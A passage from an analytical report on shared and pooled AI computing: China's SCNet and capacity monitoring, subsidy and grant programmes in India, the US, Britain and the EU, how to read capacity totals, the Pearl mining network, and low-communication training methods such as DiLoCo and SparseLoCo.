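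Users can shop for computing services on SCNet. In SCNet's first year, a profile on China Daily's website reported more than 6,000 products, 120,000 users, and prices 20 to 30 per cent below those of comparable commercial computing. SCNet's *AI Services* offers AI chips, programming notebooks, open models and tools for deploying models. Its *HPC Service* lists more than 1,000 ready-made programs for scientific work in fields such as weather, biology and engineering.

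A scientist with a simulation to run chooses a product, moves the files to the computing centre with SCNet's transfer tool and submits the job by command line, graphical menu or template. The documentation includes a guide to Slurm, the job-distributing program from section 2. SCNet advertises internal networks of 100 to 200 gigabits per second for this work, but says only that the centres connect to each other "through the internet". An internet connection is enough for moving files and jobs, but a large training run across several centres would need a much better one.

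Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national supercomputing research centre, told the news site Huanqiu that the average SCNet user has about three computing centres in use at the same time. This was offered as proof that the network is more than the sum of its parts, but it doesn't show that users combine the centres' capacity. Someone can run three unrelated jobs at three centres, just as a cloud customer can rent servers in three cities.

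Some users need several kinds of machine for one project. A laboratory in Zhengzhou that designs antibody drugs alternates between physical simulations, which suit a traditional supercomputer, and an AI model with more than ten billion parameters. Huanqiu reported in May 2026 that SCNet had helped cut a month of this computing to a week. The network joins different machines for this research, but they can pass files between stages, so they don't have to exchange data many times a minute as they would in pretraining.

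Since 2026 SCNet has also had a much larger centre of its own. The core node in Zhengzhou began trial operation on 5 February, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026), and formally opened in July with more than 100,000 AI accelerator cards, Global Times (2026) reported. The node sells time on its own chips and also manages and schedules resources for the wider network. A customer who gets a very large allocation in Zhengzhou is therefore using one site, even though they ordered through a national network.

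Using so many chips at once is difficult even there. Li Bin, a senior vice-president of the supercomputer maker Sugon, told China Securities Journal (2026) that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. He said the pretraining completed so far on Sugon's newest system had used around 10,000.

### From monitoring to settlement

A network of this kind needs several layers of software and rules to locate machines, describe them in a common way, send work to them and divide up the money. China has made much more progress on locating machines than on dividing up the money.

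Monitoring of computing capacity works today, though more than one agency does it. The National Data Administration has a platform in Shenzhen, and MIIT has a system that draws on provincial platforms. In January 2026, MIIT ordered automatic monitoring of all 31 provincial-level regions and the main computing companies by the end of the year (Wang and Sun, 2026, *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*). In September, People's Daily Online's *中国、演算能力の統合管理・監視を実現* (2026) reported that nationwide monitoring had been achieved, but the CAICT engineer it quoted said that work to connect the provincial platforms was continuing.

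Platforms also overlap at the city level. Shanghai has one platform for monitoring and scheduling and another for interconnection. Shanghai Data Bureau's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), issued jointly with the local telecoms regulator, invites suppliers to join both. Suppliers must report the type and amount of computing they have and promise stable service to local users.

Common standards have been written, and some places use them. A national committee for data standards has issued nine technical documents, which People's Daily says largely complete the framework. Under MIIT's separate scheme, the national node gives every resource a unique code, which CAICT compares to a web address. Programs use the code to find out what the machines are, where they are and how to reach them, and gateways then translate requests between providers' systems. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and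 Informatization's *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026) describes the aim as one set of identifiers, standards and rules for everyone.

That aim is still some way off. MIIT's 2025 action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, called for a fairly complete system of standards by 2026 and for public computing to be connected across the country by 2028. In June a manager at Lenovo told Wang and Yang that the country's many computing sites still lacked ways to work together, and that CAICT and others were hurrying to write standards to help.

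Scheduling works within individual platforms. Shenzhen can place a job in Guizhou, and SCNet can place one at any of its member centres. Scheduling between platforms that different organisations control is harder. In August more than 20 of these organisations joined the national test platform, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). The platform's official name still includes "test and verification", and the National Data Administration talks of speeding up the move to a full engineering version.

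Mixed hardware makes scheduling harder. Xia counts more than ten kinds of AI chip in China's data centres, with different programming tools and communication methods, so a job written for one may not run on another. Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, called scheduling mixed clusters an especially stubborn problem. He also pointed out that the free chips may be in the north when the data is in the south, and moving the data has a cost. The government has treated scheduling as a research problem. MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* invited companies and institutes to seek support for work on 22 technologies by 2026, and its task list, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, includes a system for managing different chips across regions.

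*基于动态时延感知的广域分布式算力调度技术研究* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheduling program that measures delays on the backbone network every 30 seconds, looks for faults and moves work when conditions change. Measuring every 30 seconds is frequent enough to choose a good site for a job, but chips that train one model together have to coordinate far more often, so software of this kind would not be enough by itself to pool them.

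Settlement is the least developed layer. Individual platforms can bill their own customers, and SCNet sells tools that let teams track their spending. But to settle accounts between platforms, the owners need a common unit and an agreed way to share the income. MIIT's scheme favours the card-hour, or one chip for one hour. DataCanvas sells its own unit, equal to 312 trillion FLOP/s for an hour, so an H100 at its peak would use about three units an hour. SCNet's consortium was still studying standards for common billing and settlement at the end of its first year. In June 2026, Zhang Huawei listed two questions as still open, among others: how to divide the benefits and whether the country needs a single scheduling authority.

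The planning commission answered at a press conference the same month that market forces would play the decisive role. Taking this further, Fang expects model companies to buy computing from both DataCanvas and its rivals, and to use two sites together over the new fast lines. But he thinks the customers should combine the capacity with their own software, because they care most about the cost. If he is right, the state network would supply good cables and a list of sellers, and buyers would handle the pooling themselves.

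Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, wrote in a party journal in October that China should build what he called a high-speed railway for computing power, so that computing centres can work together. He cited a test in which training across 2,000 kilometres lost little efficiency, but he also listed weaknesses in the existing network that stand in the way.

### India pays part of the bill

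India's programme resembles a marketplace with a government discount. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, the government invites companies that own or rent GPUs to quote hourly prices for each type of chip. The lowest quote becomes the reference price, and other companies can join the programme if they match it. The chips stay in the companies' data centres.

Start-ups, small firms, universities, researchers and public bodies apply through a portal that opened in March 2025. Officials check that the applicant is eligible and that the project makes sense, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the cost. In 2025 the government put the average subsidised price at roughly 65 rupees, or about 75 US cents, per GPU-hour. That is well below the $2.06 listed on SF Compute's home page in May 2026, although the dates and the mix of chips differ.

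Larger awards go through a separate competition for companies that want to build Indian foundation models. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. That is a quarter of the number in Meta's cluster for Llama 3 405B, and far more than an ordinary applicant could expect. The portal's standard service lets an approved user rent from a listed provider, but it has no function for combining chips from several providers into one cluster.

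### America, Britain and Europe grant time

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation leads it, with other federal agencies and about two dozen companies and non-profit organisations. The agencies contribute time on supercomputers they already fund, and companies such as NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon donate cloud credits or access to their systems. Researchers and teachers based in the United States submit a proposal describing their project and the resource they need. Successful applicants pay nothing. In 2025 the foundation asked for bids to run an operations centre, which would turn the pilot into a more permanent programme.

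NAIRR works more like a common application form than a pool, although its resources come from many donors. A project may receive both time on a university supercomputer and credits from a cloud company, but these remain separate systems with separate accounts, and the researcher decides what to run on each.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) started with two government-funded machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, runs competitions for time on them, with quick decisions for small projects and a fuller review for large ones. Successful applicants use the machines for free. According to CAICT's survey of foreign policies, Britain plans to increase its AI computing capacity twentyfold and build a new supercomputer in Edinburgh.

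In the European Union, a joint body called EuroHPC buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating countries. AI Factories are centres built around these machines that also offer training, advice and help with data. CAICT counted 13 of them serving 17 countries, and EuroHPC selected six more in October 2025. Start-ups and small companies can use the machines for free for research and innovation. The smallest award gives up to 5,000 GPU-hours, the middle one gives up to 50,000, and companies that need more must go through a competitive review.

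These amounts are useful for fine-tuning or for training a small model, but they are small next to the largest runs, since 50,000 GPU-hours would keep Meta's 16,384 chips busy for only about three hours. The three programmes choose users by the quality or purpose of their proposals, whereas SF Compute would sell to the highest bidder. This helps people with good ideas and no money, but applicants have to wait for a decision and fit their work to the length of the award.

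An ordinary award in any of the three grants time on named systems. EuroHPC has commissioned a federation platform so that users can sign in once and reach supercomputers in several countries, much as SCNet's users can. This makes it easier to move a project from one machine to another, but training one model on both would take more than a shared login. In Britain, Isambard-AI has NVIDIA chips and the original Dawn system has Intel ones, so anyone using them together would face the same mixed-hardware problem that Tang and Xia describe in China.

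## How much capacity do platforms report, and what do the figures count?

Platforms report their size in different units and rarely publish the most capacity a customer has used in one job. Salad counts the gaming PCs active on its network each day. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports more than 60,000 of them. SCNet, China's National Supercomputing Internet, counts processors, and has 250,000 GPU cards and more than 3.5 million CPU cores according to Wu (2026). China's industry ministry, MIIT, adds up the speed of AI hardware across the whole country, whether or not the owners share it. This total reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, according to Zhou and Zhao (2026) in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*.

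The table distinguishes between hardware that a platform lists for customers, monitors, or can send jobs to, and hardware that is active on a given day or works on one job. Only the entry for Templar, a network whose contributors train a language model together over the internet, describes a single job.

| Platform | Date | Total | Unit | What it counts | Largest single cluster | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
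| China, whole country | End of September 2026 | 2,592 | EFLOPS | Installed | At least 100,000 cards, in Zhengzhou | Zhou and Zhao |
| China's national test platform | August 2026 | 1.45 million | PFLOPS | Monitored | Probably the Zhengzhou cluster | Yicai |
| SCNet | Mid-2026 | 250,000 | GPU cards | Schedulable | About 100,000 cards, in Zhengzhou | Wu |
| Salad | Mid-2026 | 60,000 | Consumer GPUs | Active daily | None (separate PCs) | Tom's Hardware |
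| DGX Cloud Lepton | May 2025 | "Tens of thousands" | GPUs | Listed | Not published | NVIDIA's launch announcement |
| India's portal | Late 2025 | About 38,000 | GPUs and other AI chips | Listed | Not published | Indian government |
| Templar | December 2025 | 0.9 | EFLOPS, achieved | Used in one job | Not published | Epoch AI |

NVIDIA's figure for Lepton is the vaguest and dates from the launch. In India, the 4,096 H100s promised to Sarvam are about a ninth of the portal's total.

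### How China's totals fit together

In June 2026 the test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory monitored 1.37 million PFLOPS, which People's Daily gave as about 72 per cent of the national total. That implies a national total of about 1.9 million PFLOPS, or 1,900 EFLOPS, close to the 1,882 EFLOPS that MIIT had published in April, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. So the 72 per cent is probably the capacity monitored in June as a share of a national total from the spring.

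China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives a newer total of 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June, which would put the monitored share at about 63 per cent. In August, Global Times (2026) still reported that the platform was connected to around 70 per cent of the country's AI computing, while HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* cited state television's figure of "over 60 per cent".

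The platform was not losing machines. By late August it monitored 1.45 million PFLOPS, as Yicai reported, but the country was adding hardware faster than the platform was connecting it. Measured against the September total, the August figure is only 56 per cent. (MIIT's own monitoring system is a different count.)

The national total has risen by 63 per cent in nine months, from the 1,590 EFLOPS that *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (Global Times, 2026) gives for the end of 2025. Zhou and Zhao give a yearly growth rate of 146 per cent, which implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025. The last three months of 2025 would then have added some 540 EFLOPS, more than any quarter of 2026 so far. The jump could come from new machines or from a more complete count of old ones, and the published totals don't separate the two.

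Two other official figures are easy to confuse with these. UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) reports that MIIT's platform for connecting computing providers had gathered 362 EFLOPS by the end of September. That is 14 per cent of the national total, and probably closer than that total is to what an outside customer could find through the ministry's scheme. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* quotes the head of the National Data Administration as saying that China has more than 3.1 million PFLOPS. That figure covers all kinds of computing, including ordinary servers that would be of little use for training a large model.

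### Converting the totals to H100s

Yicai specifies 16-bit precision for the monitored capacity, and UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) does the same for the national total in June. An H100 runs at about one PFLOPS at that precision, so the conversion is simple on paper:

- 1.37 million PFLOPS, monitored in June, equals about 1.37 million H100s.
- 1.45 million PFLOPS, monitored in August, equals about 1.45 million.
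- 2,592 EFLOPS, the national total in September, equals about 2.6 million.

This assumes that the owners did not report the doubled speeds that manufacturers often advertise (see section 1). If every owner had, the national total would fall to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Some owners may also have reported 8-bit speeds, which are typically twice as high again. No official announcement describes how MIIT checks for this.

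An H100-equivalent also measures speed rather than the number of chips. Shenzhen's new cluster is rated at 11,000 PFLOPS and uses more than 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to Global Times, so each chip is rated at no more than about 1.1 PFLOPS. Many older Chinese chips are far slower. Ten chips that each have a tenth of an H100's speed add up to one H100-equivalent, but they need more connections between them and usually more electricity than one H100.

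SCNet's 250,000 cards can't be converted to H100-equivalents because no total speed has been published for them. *Китайским национальным суперкомпьютерным интернетом пользуется уже 1,7 млн человек* (2026) reports that Chinese-made equipment provides more than 95 per cent of the network's resources. The network would have 125,000 H100-equivalents if its average card were half as fast as an H100, and 25,000 if it were a tenth as fast.

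The computing power of Salad's machines can at least be estimated as a range. By NVIDIA's specifications, an RTX 3090 gaming card reaches about 0.07 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision and the newer RTX 4090 about 0.17. Sixty thousand cards would therefore equal roughly 4,000 H100s if all were 3090s, or 10,000 if all were 4090s. Even the higher figure is below the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

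### Why a sum is not a machine

About 100,000 of SCNet's 250,000 cards are in one building in Zhengzhou. If the other 150,000 are spread evenly over the network's roughly 30 other centres, each centre has about 5,000. Zhengzhou therefore offers the most capacity for a single training run, and the cards elsewhere add nothing to that run unless someone finds a way to train across sites.

The Zhengzhou cluster, which its maker Sugon calls the Sugon 8000, fits in a machine room of 2,000 square metres, according to Global Times, with 1,500 tons of hardware and more than 1,600 kilometres of cable. Xataka's *Entrenar grandes modelos exige cada vez más hardware* reports more than 13,000 servers, which works out to about eight cards per server, and network ports that carry 800 gigabits per second. These ports are as fast as those in NVIDIA's DGX B300, so the cluster has the kind of internal network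 that large training runs need.

Even so, most customers use only a small part of the cluster. Xataka reports that it was close to full load while handling more than 6,000 tasks at once, an average of at most 17 cards per task. But *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that more than 70 applications had scaled to 10,000 cards. By October, more than 20 had run on the full system, according to Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026).

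Those full-system runs are good evidence that the cards can work together, but they don't show that anyone has trained a language model on all 100,000. The research Sugon presented in October ranged from material properties to simulations of celestial bodies. SCNet has 250,000 cards in total, with about 100,000 in its largest cluster. Its largest reported training run used about 10,000 cards, according to Sugon's Li Bin (section 3).

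Figures for the whole network suggest even smaller jobs. SCNet handles more than 300,000 jobs on an average day, according to *Китайским национальным суперкомпьютерным интернетом пользуется уже 1,7 млн человек*. If all 250,000 cards ran around the clock, they would provide 6 million card-hours a day, or an average of at most 20 per job, which eight cards would use in two and a half hours. A few jobs are very large, many are tiny, and some use only CPUs, but the average is consistent with a network that serves many separate users.

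National capacity is even more scattered. At the end of September, China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each, up from 42 clusters of that size at the end of 2025, Interfax reports. The eight hubs of East Data, West Computing held more than 80 per cent of national AI capacity in March, according to People's Daily. Qingyang in Gansu, one of those hubs, had more than 110,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025 and expects to pass 200,000 by the end of 2026, with 22 new data-centre buildings planned this year. That would nominally be 200,000 H100-equivalents in one city, but the figure doesn't show how many could work on the same model.

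The combined capacity of separate clusters is a more useful figure for inference than for training. Li told Global Times that the Zhengzhou cluster could meet 5 to 10 per cent of China's current demand for tokens if it were used for nothing else. Ten such clusters in ten cities could in principle serve ten times as many requests.

### The "6,000 times" comparison

In April The Star carried a *South China Morning Post* article about a possible "dark pool" of Chinese computing power. According to the article, MIIT's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS was more than 6,000 times the total for China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. That implies a total of about 0.31 EFLOPS for those entries.

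Most of this gap comes from comparing figures at different levels of precision, as the article partly acknowledges. The Top500 measures 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need when small rounding errors would spoil a simulation. AI training tolerates much less precision, so MIIT's total is for 16-bit arithmetic, which chips can do far faster. An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and about 990 trillion at 16 bits, or about 15 times as many.

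The article estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would fall to between 120 and 230 at the Top500's precision, which cuts the ratio from 6,000 to between 400 and 700. This correction is rough because the ratio of a chip's speeds at the two precisions varies greatly from chip to chip, and some AI chips can barely do 64-bit arithmetic.

The remaining gap exists mostly because the two figures count different machines. The Top500 ranks individual supercomputers that their owners choose to enter, while MIIT's total includes commercial data centres across the country. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, told the newspaper in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced systems. The ranking also uses the speed a machine reaches on a test problem, which is always lower than the peak speed in its specifications.

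Two months later, China's LingSheng supercomputer in Shenzhen took first place in the June 2026 ranking with 2.198 EFLOPS, according to Zhang (2026), in *WEC2026世界算力博览会盛启，共绘算力产业新图景*. Adding it to the earlier 0.31 EFLOPS gives about 2.5. MIIT's total for the same month was 2,185 EFLOPS, so the uncorrected ratio drops from 6,000 to roughly 870, and the corrected one to between 55 and 110. The ratios fell because the owner of one very fast machine entered it in the ranking, not because China's computing power had shrunk.

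### Peak speed, double listing and idle chips

Real training runs reach only a fraction of peak speed, and Epoch AI assumes about 30 per cent for a large data centre. If all of China's AI chips were training models at that rate, the 2,592 EFLOPS would deliver about 780 EFLOPS of useful work. Wang Yue of CAICT, quoted by UDN, points out that two sites with equal hardware can perform considerably differently depending on how engineers divide the job, how they manage network congestion and how quickly they recover from faults.

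Templar's 0.9 EFLOPS, by contrast, is an achieved speed. It equals 900 H100s running at an impossible 100 per cent of peak, or about 3,000 at a more realistic 30 per cent. Comparing it with another platform's peak total would therefore make Templar look about a third of its actual size. Epoch AI compares it with the achieved speed of a leading data centre, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, and finds Templar about 300 times slower. But the Fairwater estimate assumes 8-bit training. If Templar trains at 16 bits, comparing both at 16 bits would roughly halve the gap.

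Adding platforms' totals together overstates capacity because the same chips can be listed on more than one platform. Chen reports that the Zhengzhou cluster, by joining SCNet, also joined the national integrated network. The same 100,000 cards can therefore appear in SCNet's total, the monitored total and MIIT's national total. Commercial marketplaces have the same problem. A cloud company that offers 1,000 idle GPUs on three marketplaces adds 3,000 to their combined listings, and a marketplace that gathers other clouds' offers may count them a fourth time. Once a customer rents the chips, the other listings are wrong until someone updates them.

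A total also includes the idle capacity that Xia Lixue described (see section 3). According to UDN, CAICT found that equipment filled more than 75 per cent of data-centre racks in only seven provinces. Empty racks don't add FLOP/s to the national total, but a data centre with empty racks looks larger than it is when its owner quotes planned capacity.

Idle chips are at least available, whereas the Zhengzhou cluster's 100,000 cards are already close to full load, so a new customer can't rent them. Other chips are unsuitable for training because they have too little memory or run only certain software. Owners of suitable chips may prefer to sell inference. Interfax cites a forecast by Liu Wenqiang, vice-president of a Chinese industry research centre, that inference will account for 85 per cent of the country's AI computing by 2030.

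### Pearl's busy GPUs

Hardware can also run at full speed without doing any AI work. Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in 2026, pays people to run large matrix multiplications on their GPUs. Its promoters presented the mining as useful AI computation because matrix multiplication is the main arithmetic in AI models. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimated that the network had the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090 cards, drew 112 megawatts and produced no useful AI computation.

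At 0.07 PFLOPS per card, that would be about 22,000 H100-equivalents, more than Meta's cluster for Llama 3 405B. The number of cards is estimated from the network's total mining speed. It implies 75 trillion attempts per second per card, the bottom of Basu's range for a 3090. Basu also had data on 8,012 machines in AlphaPool, a group of miners that supplied about a fifth of the network's speed. If each machine ran at the midpoint of its speed class, the average machine was about twice as fast as the assumed 3090. If the rest of the network was similar, the whole network had closer to 160,000 machines.

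A miner multiplies two matrices, adding noise that the protocol prescribes, and earns a reward if a code computed from the result happens to fall below a target. The network checks that the multiplication is correct but not where the matrices came from, and Pearl's own example program fills them with random numbers.

Basu tested this by writing a miner that used only random matrices. AlphaPool accepted 44 of its results, three from an NVIDIA card and 41 from an AMD card. Basu also examined the most widely used mining program and found 4,803 pieces of text related to mining but none related to common AI software. The program used 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of GPU memory, less than the 16 to 40 gigabytes Basu would have expected for a language model answering requests at that scale.

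The experiment proves that Pearl pays for useless multiplications. The claim that the whole network did nothing useful is less certain, because a text search can miss hidden code and the 8,012 machines belonged to the 15 largest miners in one pool. But miners have a reason to leave AI out, since Basu estimates that running a real model alongside the mining would slow the mining by 10 to 30 per cent.

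Together AI, a cloud company that works with Pearl, sells access to a language model at a discount linked to the currency. Basu says the model runs on Together AI's own GPUs and mining income only subsidises the price. The mining-industry site Hashrate Index is less critical of Pearl, but also describes most of the network's work as "inference nobody bought".

Even with better matrices, Pearl would not be a training cluster, because each miner's attempts are independent. The GPUs do not need to exchange intermediate results, so home internet connections are good enough. This allowed the network to grow large quickly, but it also means that the network's size does not show how large a model the same machines could train.

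The mining affected people who wanted GPUs for other work. On Vast.ai, the share of cheaper GPUs in use rose from 57 to 94 per cent after the mining program came out, and their average price rose 38 per cent. Prices for data-centre GPUs, which fewer miners rented, rose about 15 per cent over the same period, so Basu attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. This assumes that prices for both groups would otherwise have risen by the same percentage. Six months of stable prices beforehand make that plausible but don't prove it. Viewed alone, Vast.ai's utilisation that month could be mistaken for a boom in demand for AI computing.

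## How can separate clusters train one model?

Unlike Pearl's miners, sites that train one model with ordinary data parallelism need each other's results after every step. Section 1 gave Epoch AI's estimate that training a model with 671 billion parameters in this way, over home internet connections, would take about 5,000 years. The calculation has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, the model that Epoch AI used as its example, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In batches of 63 million tokens, that makes about 235,000 training steps.
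2. At every step, each participant has to transfer about twice the size of the gradient. That is 2 × 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each, or 43 trillion bits.
3. At 60 megabits per second, 43 trillion bits take about eight days.
4. Multiplying eight days by 235,000 steps gives about 5,000 years.

Even over the 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing (section 3), each exchange would take about seven minutes, and the run would spend more than three years on communication alone.

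Engineers can cut that time by having the sites exchange data less often, send less each time, or keep training while they send. They can also divide the model among the machines, so no machine has to hold or send all of it.

### Exchanging data less often

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, on which most later work builds. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others. One round works like this:

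1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site takes *H* inner steps, which are ordinary training steps. Its chips exchange gradients over the site's fast network, but no data leaves the site. Because the data differ, site *i* finishes with its own version of the weights, θᵢ.
3. Each site calculates its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, which is the total change it has made during the round.
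4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients.
5. In the outer step, every site applies this average to the weights it had at the start of the round. All the sites now have identical weights again, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00. After 500 inner steps, it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, their average is 0.08, and a simple outer step sets the weight to 0.92 at both sites. DiLoCo's outer step also uses momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in one direction moves further. Douillard and colleagues found that the method performed poorly without momentum.

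DiLoCo changes the training calculation as well as reducing communication between sites. In ordinary training, all the sites compute every gradient from the same weights. With DiLoCo, they share the same weights only at the first inner step of each round, and their weights then diverge until the next outer step. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the resulting model is as good.

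Douillard and colleagues tested it on a model with 150 million parameters. After 24,000 ordinary steps, eight workers continued the training for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as many exchanges. Taking eight times as many ordinary steps one after another gave the best result, 14.72, but would take eight times as long. Increasing the number of inner steps per round from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

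The largest of these models had only 400 million parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, later trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with DiLoCo. They also used simulations to estimate the bandwidth that a 671-billion-parameter model would need. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips computing for half the time, while DiLoCo with 300 inner steps needed 1.7. A good commercial connection can supply that, but a typical home connection can't.

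A pseudo-gradient is as large as the model, so each exchange would still take eight days over a home connection. With 500 inner steps between exchanges, the 5,000-year run would need only 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, but these would still take more than ten years in total.

### Sending data while training continues

In basic DiLoCo, the chips wait during each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) removes much of this wait. It divides the model's parameters into groups, and the sites synchronise one group at a time while they continue training.

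In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) divided a model of about one billion parameters into three groups of layers. Each site sent a third of the model's update every five steps, instead of the whole update every 15. This reduced the largest message from 35 to 12 megabytes, and the final loss (the model's average prediction error) stayed the same.

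Streaming spreads the traffic out but doesn't reduce the total. It helps most when the exchange is shorter than the computation. The sites in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run, for example, computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for seven, so Epoch AI thinks streaming could have overlapped much of the synchronisation with computation. An exchange that takes eight days would still hold up the sites unless they computed for eight days between exchanges.

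Streaming DiLoCo also stores each number in 4 bits instead of the usual 32. According to Epoch AI, fewer exchanges, fewer bits per number and overlapping communication together reduce the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

### Sending only the largest changes

SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues propose, keeps DiLoCo's inner steps but shrinks the pseudo-gradient much further. Each site sends only the largest entries, rounds them heavily, and saves whatever it didn't send for later rounds. If Δ is a site's pseudo-gradient and *e* is the remainder it has saved, the site calculates:

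- *a* = β*e* + Δ
- *s* = Q(Top-*k*(*a*))
- new *e* = *a* − *s*

In the first line, the site adds the new pseudo-gradient to the old remainder, which it first reduces slightly by multiplying it by β = 0.95. In the second, Top-*k* keeps the *k* entries furthest from zero, and Q quantises them, meaning that it rounds each one to one of a few permitted values. The site sends the result, *s*. The third line puts everything that the site left out, including the rounding error, into the new remainder. Once the sites have exchanged their messages, each of them makes the same outer step:

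- new θ = θ − α × (the average of all the sites' *s*)

The outer learning rate, α, sets the size of the step and is often 1.

In this example, a site may send one entry from a block of four. In the first round, *a* is (0.02, −0.30, 0.05, 0.08). The site sends the second entry, rounded to −0.28, and saves the remainder, (0.02, −0.02, 0.05, 0.08). If the next pseudo-gradient is (0.01, 0.04, 0.03, 0.09), the new *a* is about (0.03, 0.02, 0.08, 0.17), and the site sends the fourth entry. That entry was too small to send in the first round, but most of its value carried over to the second.

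SparseLoCo has no outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues first added Top-*k* to DiLoCo and kept the momentum, but the model trained badly when the sites sent few entries. They suspect that momentum kept repeating the few large changes that were sent. The remainder seems to serve the same purpose as momentum without this side effect, because it is also a fading record of earlier changes.

An experiment with a 512-million-parameter model supports this explanation. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.760 with momentum and 2.868 without it. The loss was 2.761 when each site kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of the momentum's entries after every round, much as SparseLoCo removes what it has just sent.

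Sarfi and colleagues then compared the methods on a model of the same size, with eight sites and 15 inner steps. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 while sending about 3 per cent of the entries. Each site's message was 17 megabytes, compared with about one gigabyte in ordinary training, and the sites exchanged 163 messages instead of 2,445. Each site therefore sent roughly 900 times less data.

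Sending more entries didn't always lower the loss. When the sites sent 25 per cent of them, the loss rose to 2.77, probably because little was left in the remainder to act as momentum. When they sent 0.8 per cent, the loss was 2.79 because they shared too little. Rounding the entries to four values, which takes 2 bits, barely raised the loss, but rounding to two values raised it to 4.79.

### From 288 gigabytes to two

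Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters at up to 20 sites. They divided the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 entries and sent the 64 largest from each. An entry took up 14 bits: 2 for its value and 12 for its position in the block, since 12 bits can distinguish 2¹² = 4,096 positions. The compression follows from these numbers:

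- Uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
- Compressed block: 64 × 14 = 896 bits
- Ratio: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

The ratio would be only 73 if compared with 16-bit numbers. The sites also exchange data only once per round of 30 inner steps. Each site therefore sends about 4,400 times less data per step than it would by sending a 32-bit gradient at every step.

Positions take up six-sevenths of the compressed message, so a more compact code for them would shrink it further. In theory, 7.4 bits per position would be enough, which would raise the compression ratio to about 219. Lidin and colleagues found that codes close to this limit slowed the system too much, but Sarfi and colleagues report one that adds hardly any delay.

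At 32 bits each, 72 billion numbers take 288 gigabytes. Dividing that by 146 leaves just under 2 gigabytes for each site to send. Each site also needs the updates from all the others, which means 19 downloads if there are 20 sites.

| Transfer at one of 20 sites | Size | Time at 500 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Upload of the uncompressed pseudo-gradient | 288 gigabytes | 77 minutes |
| Upload of the compressed version | 2 gigabytes | 32 seconds |
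| Download of 19 compressed updates | 37 gigabytes | 10 minutes |

Each site uploads its update only once, to cloud storage, and the other sites download it from there. This suits ordinary internet connections, which usually download faster than they upload.

These times don't match the ones that Lidin and colleagues report. They give an average of 70 seconds for all the communication in a round, with downloads at no more than 500 megabits per second and uploads at no more than 110. At 110 megabits per second, the upload alone would take well over two minutes. Lidin and colleagues may have mixed up the units, because their figures would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which are eight times larger. Each round included 20 minutes of computation, so the chips would be computing for about 94 per cent of the time with 70 seconds of communication, but for only two-thirds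 of it with ten minutes.

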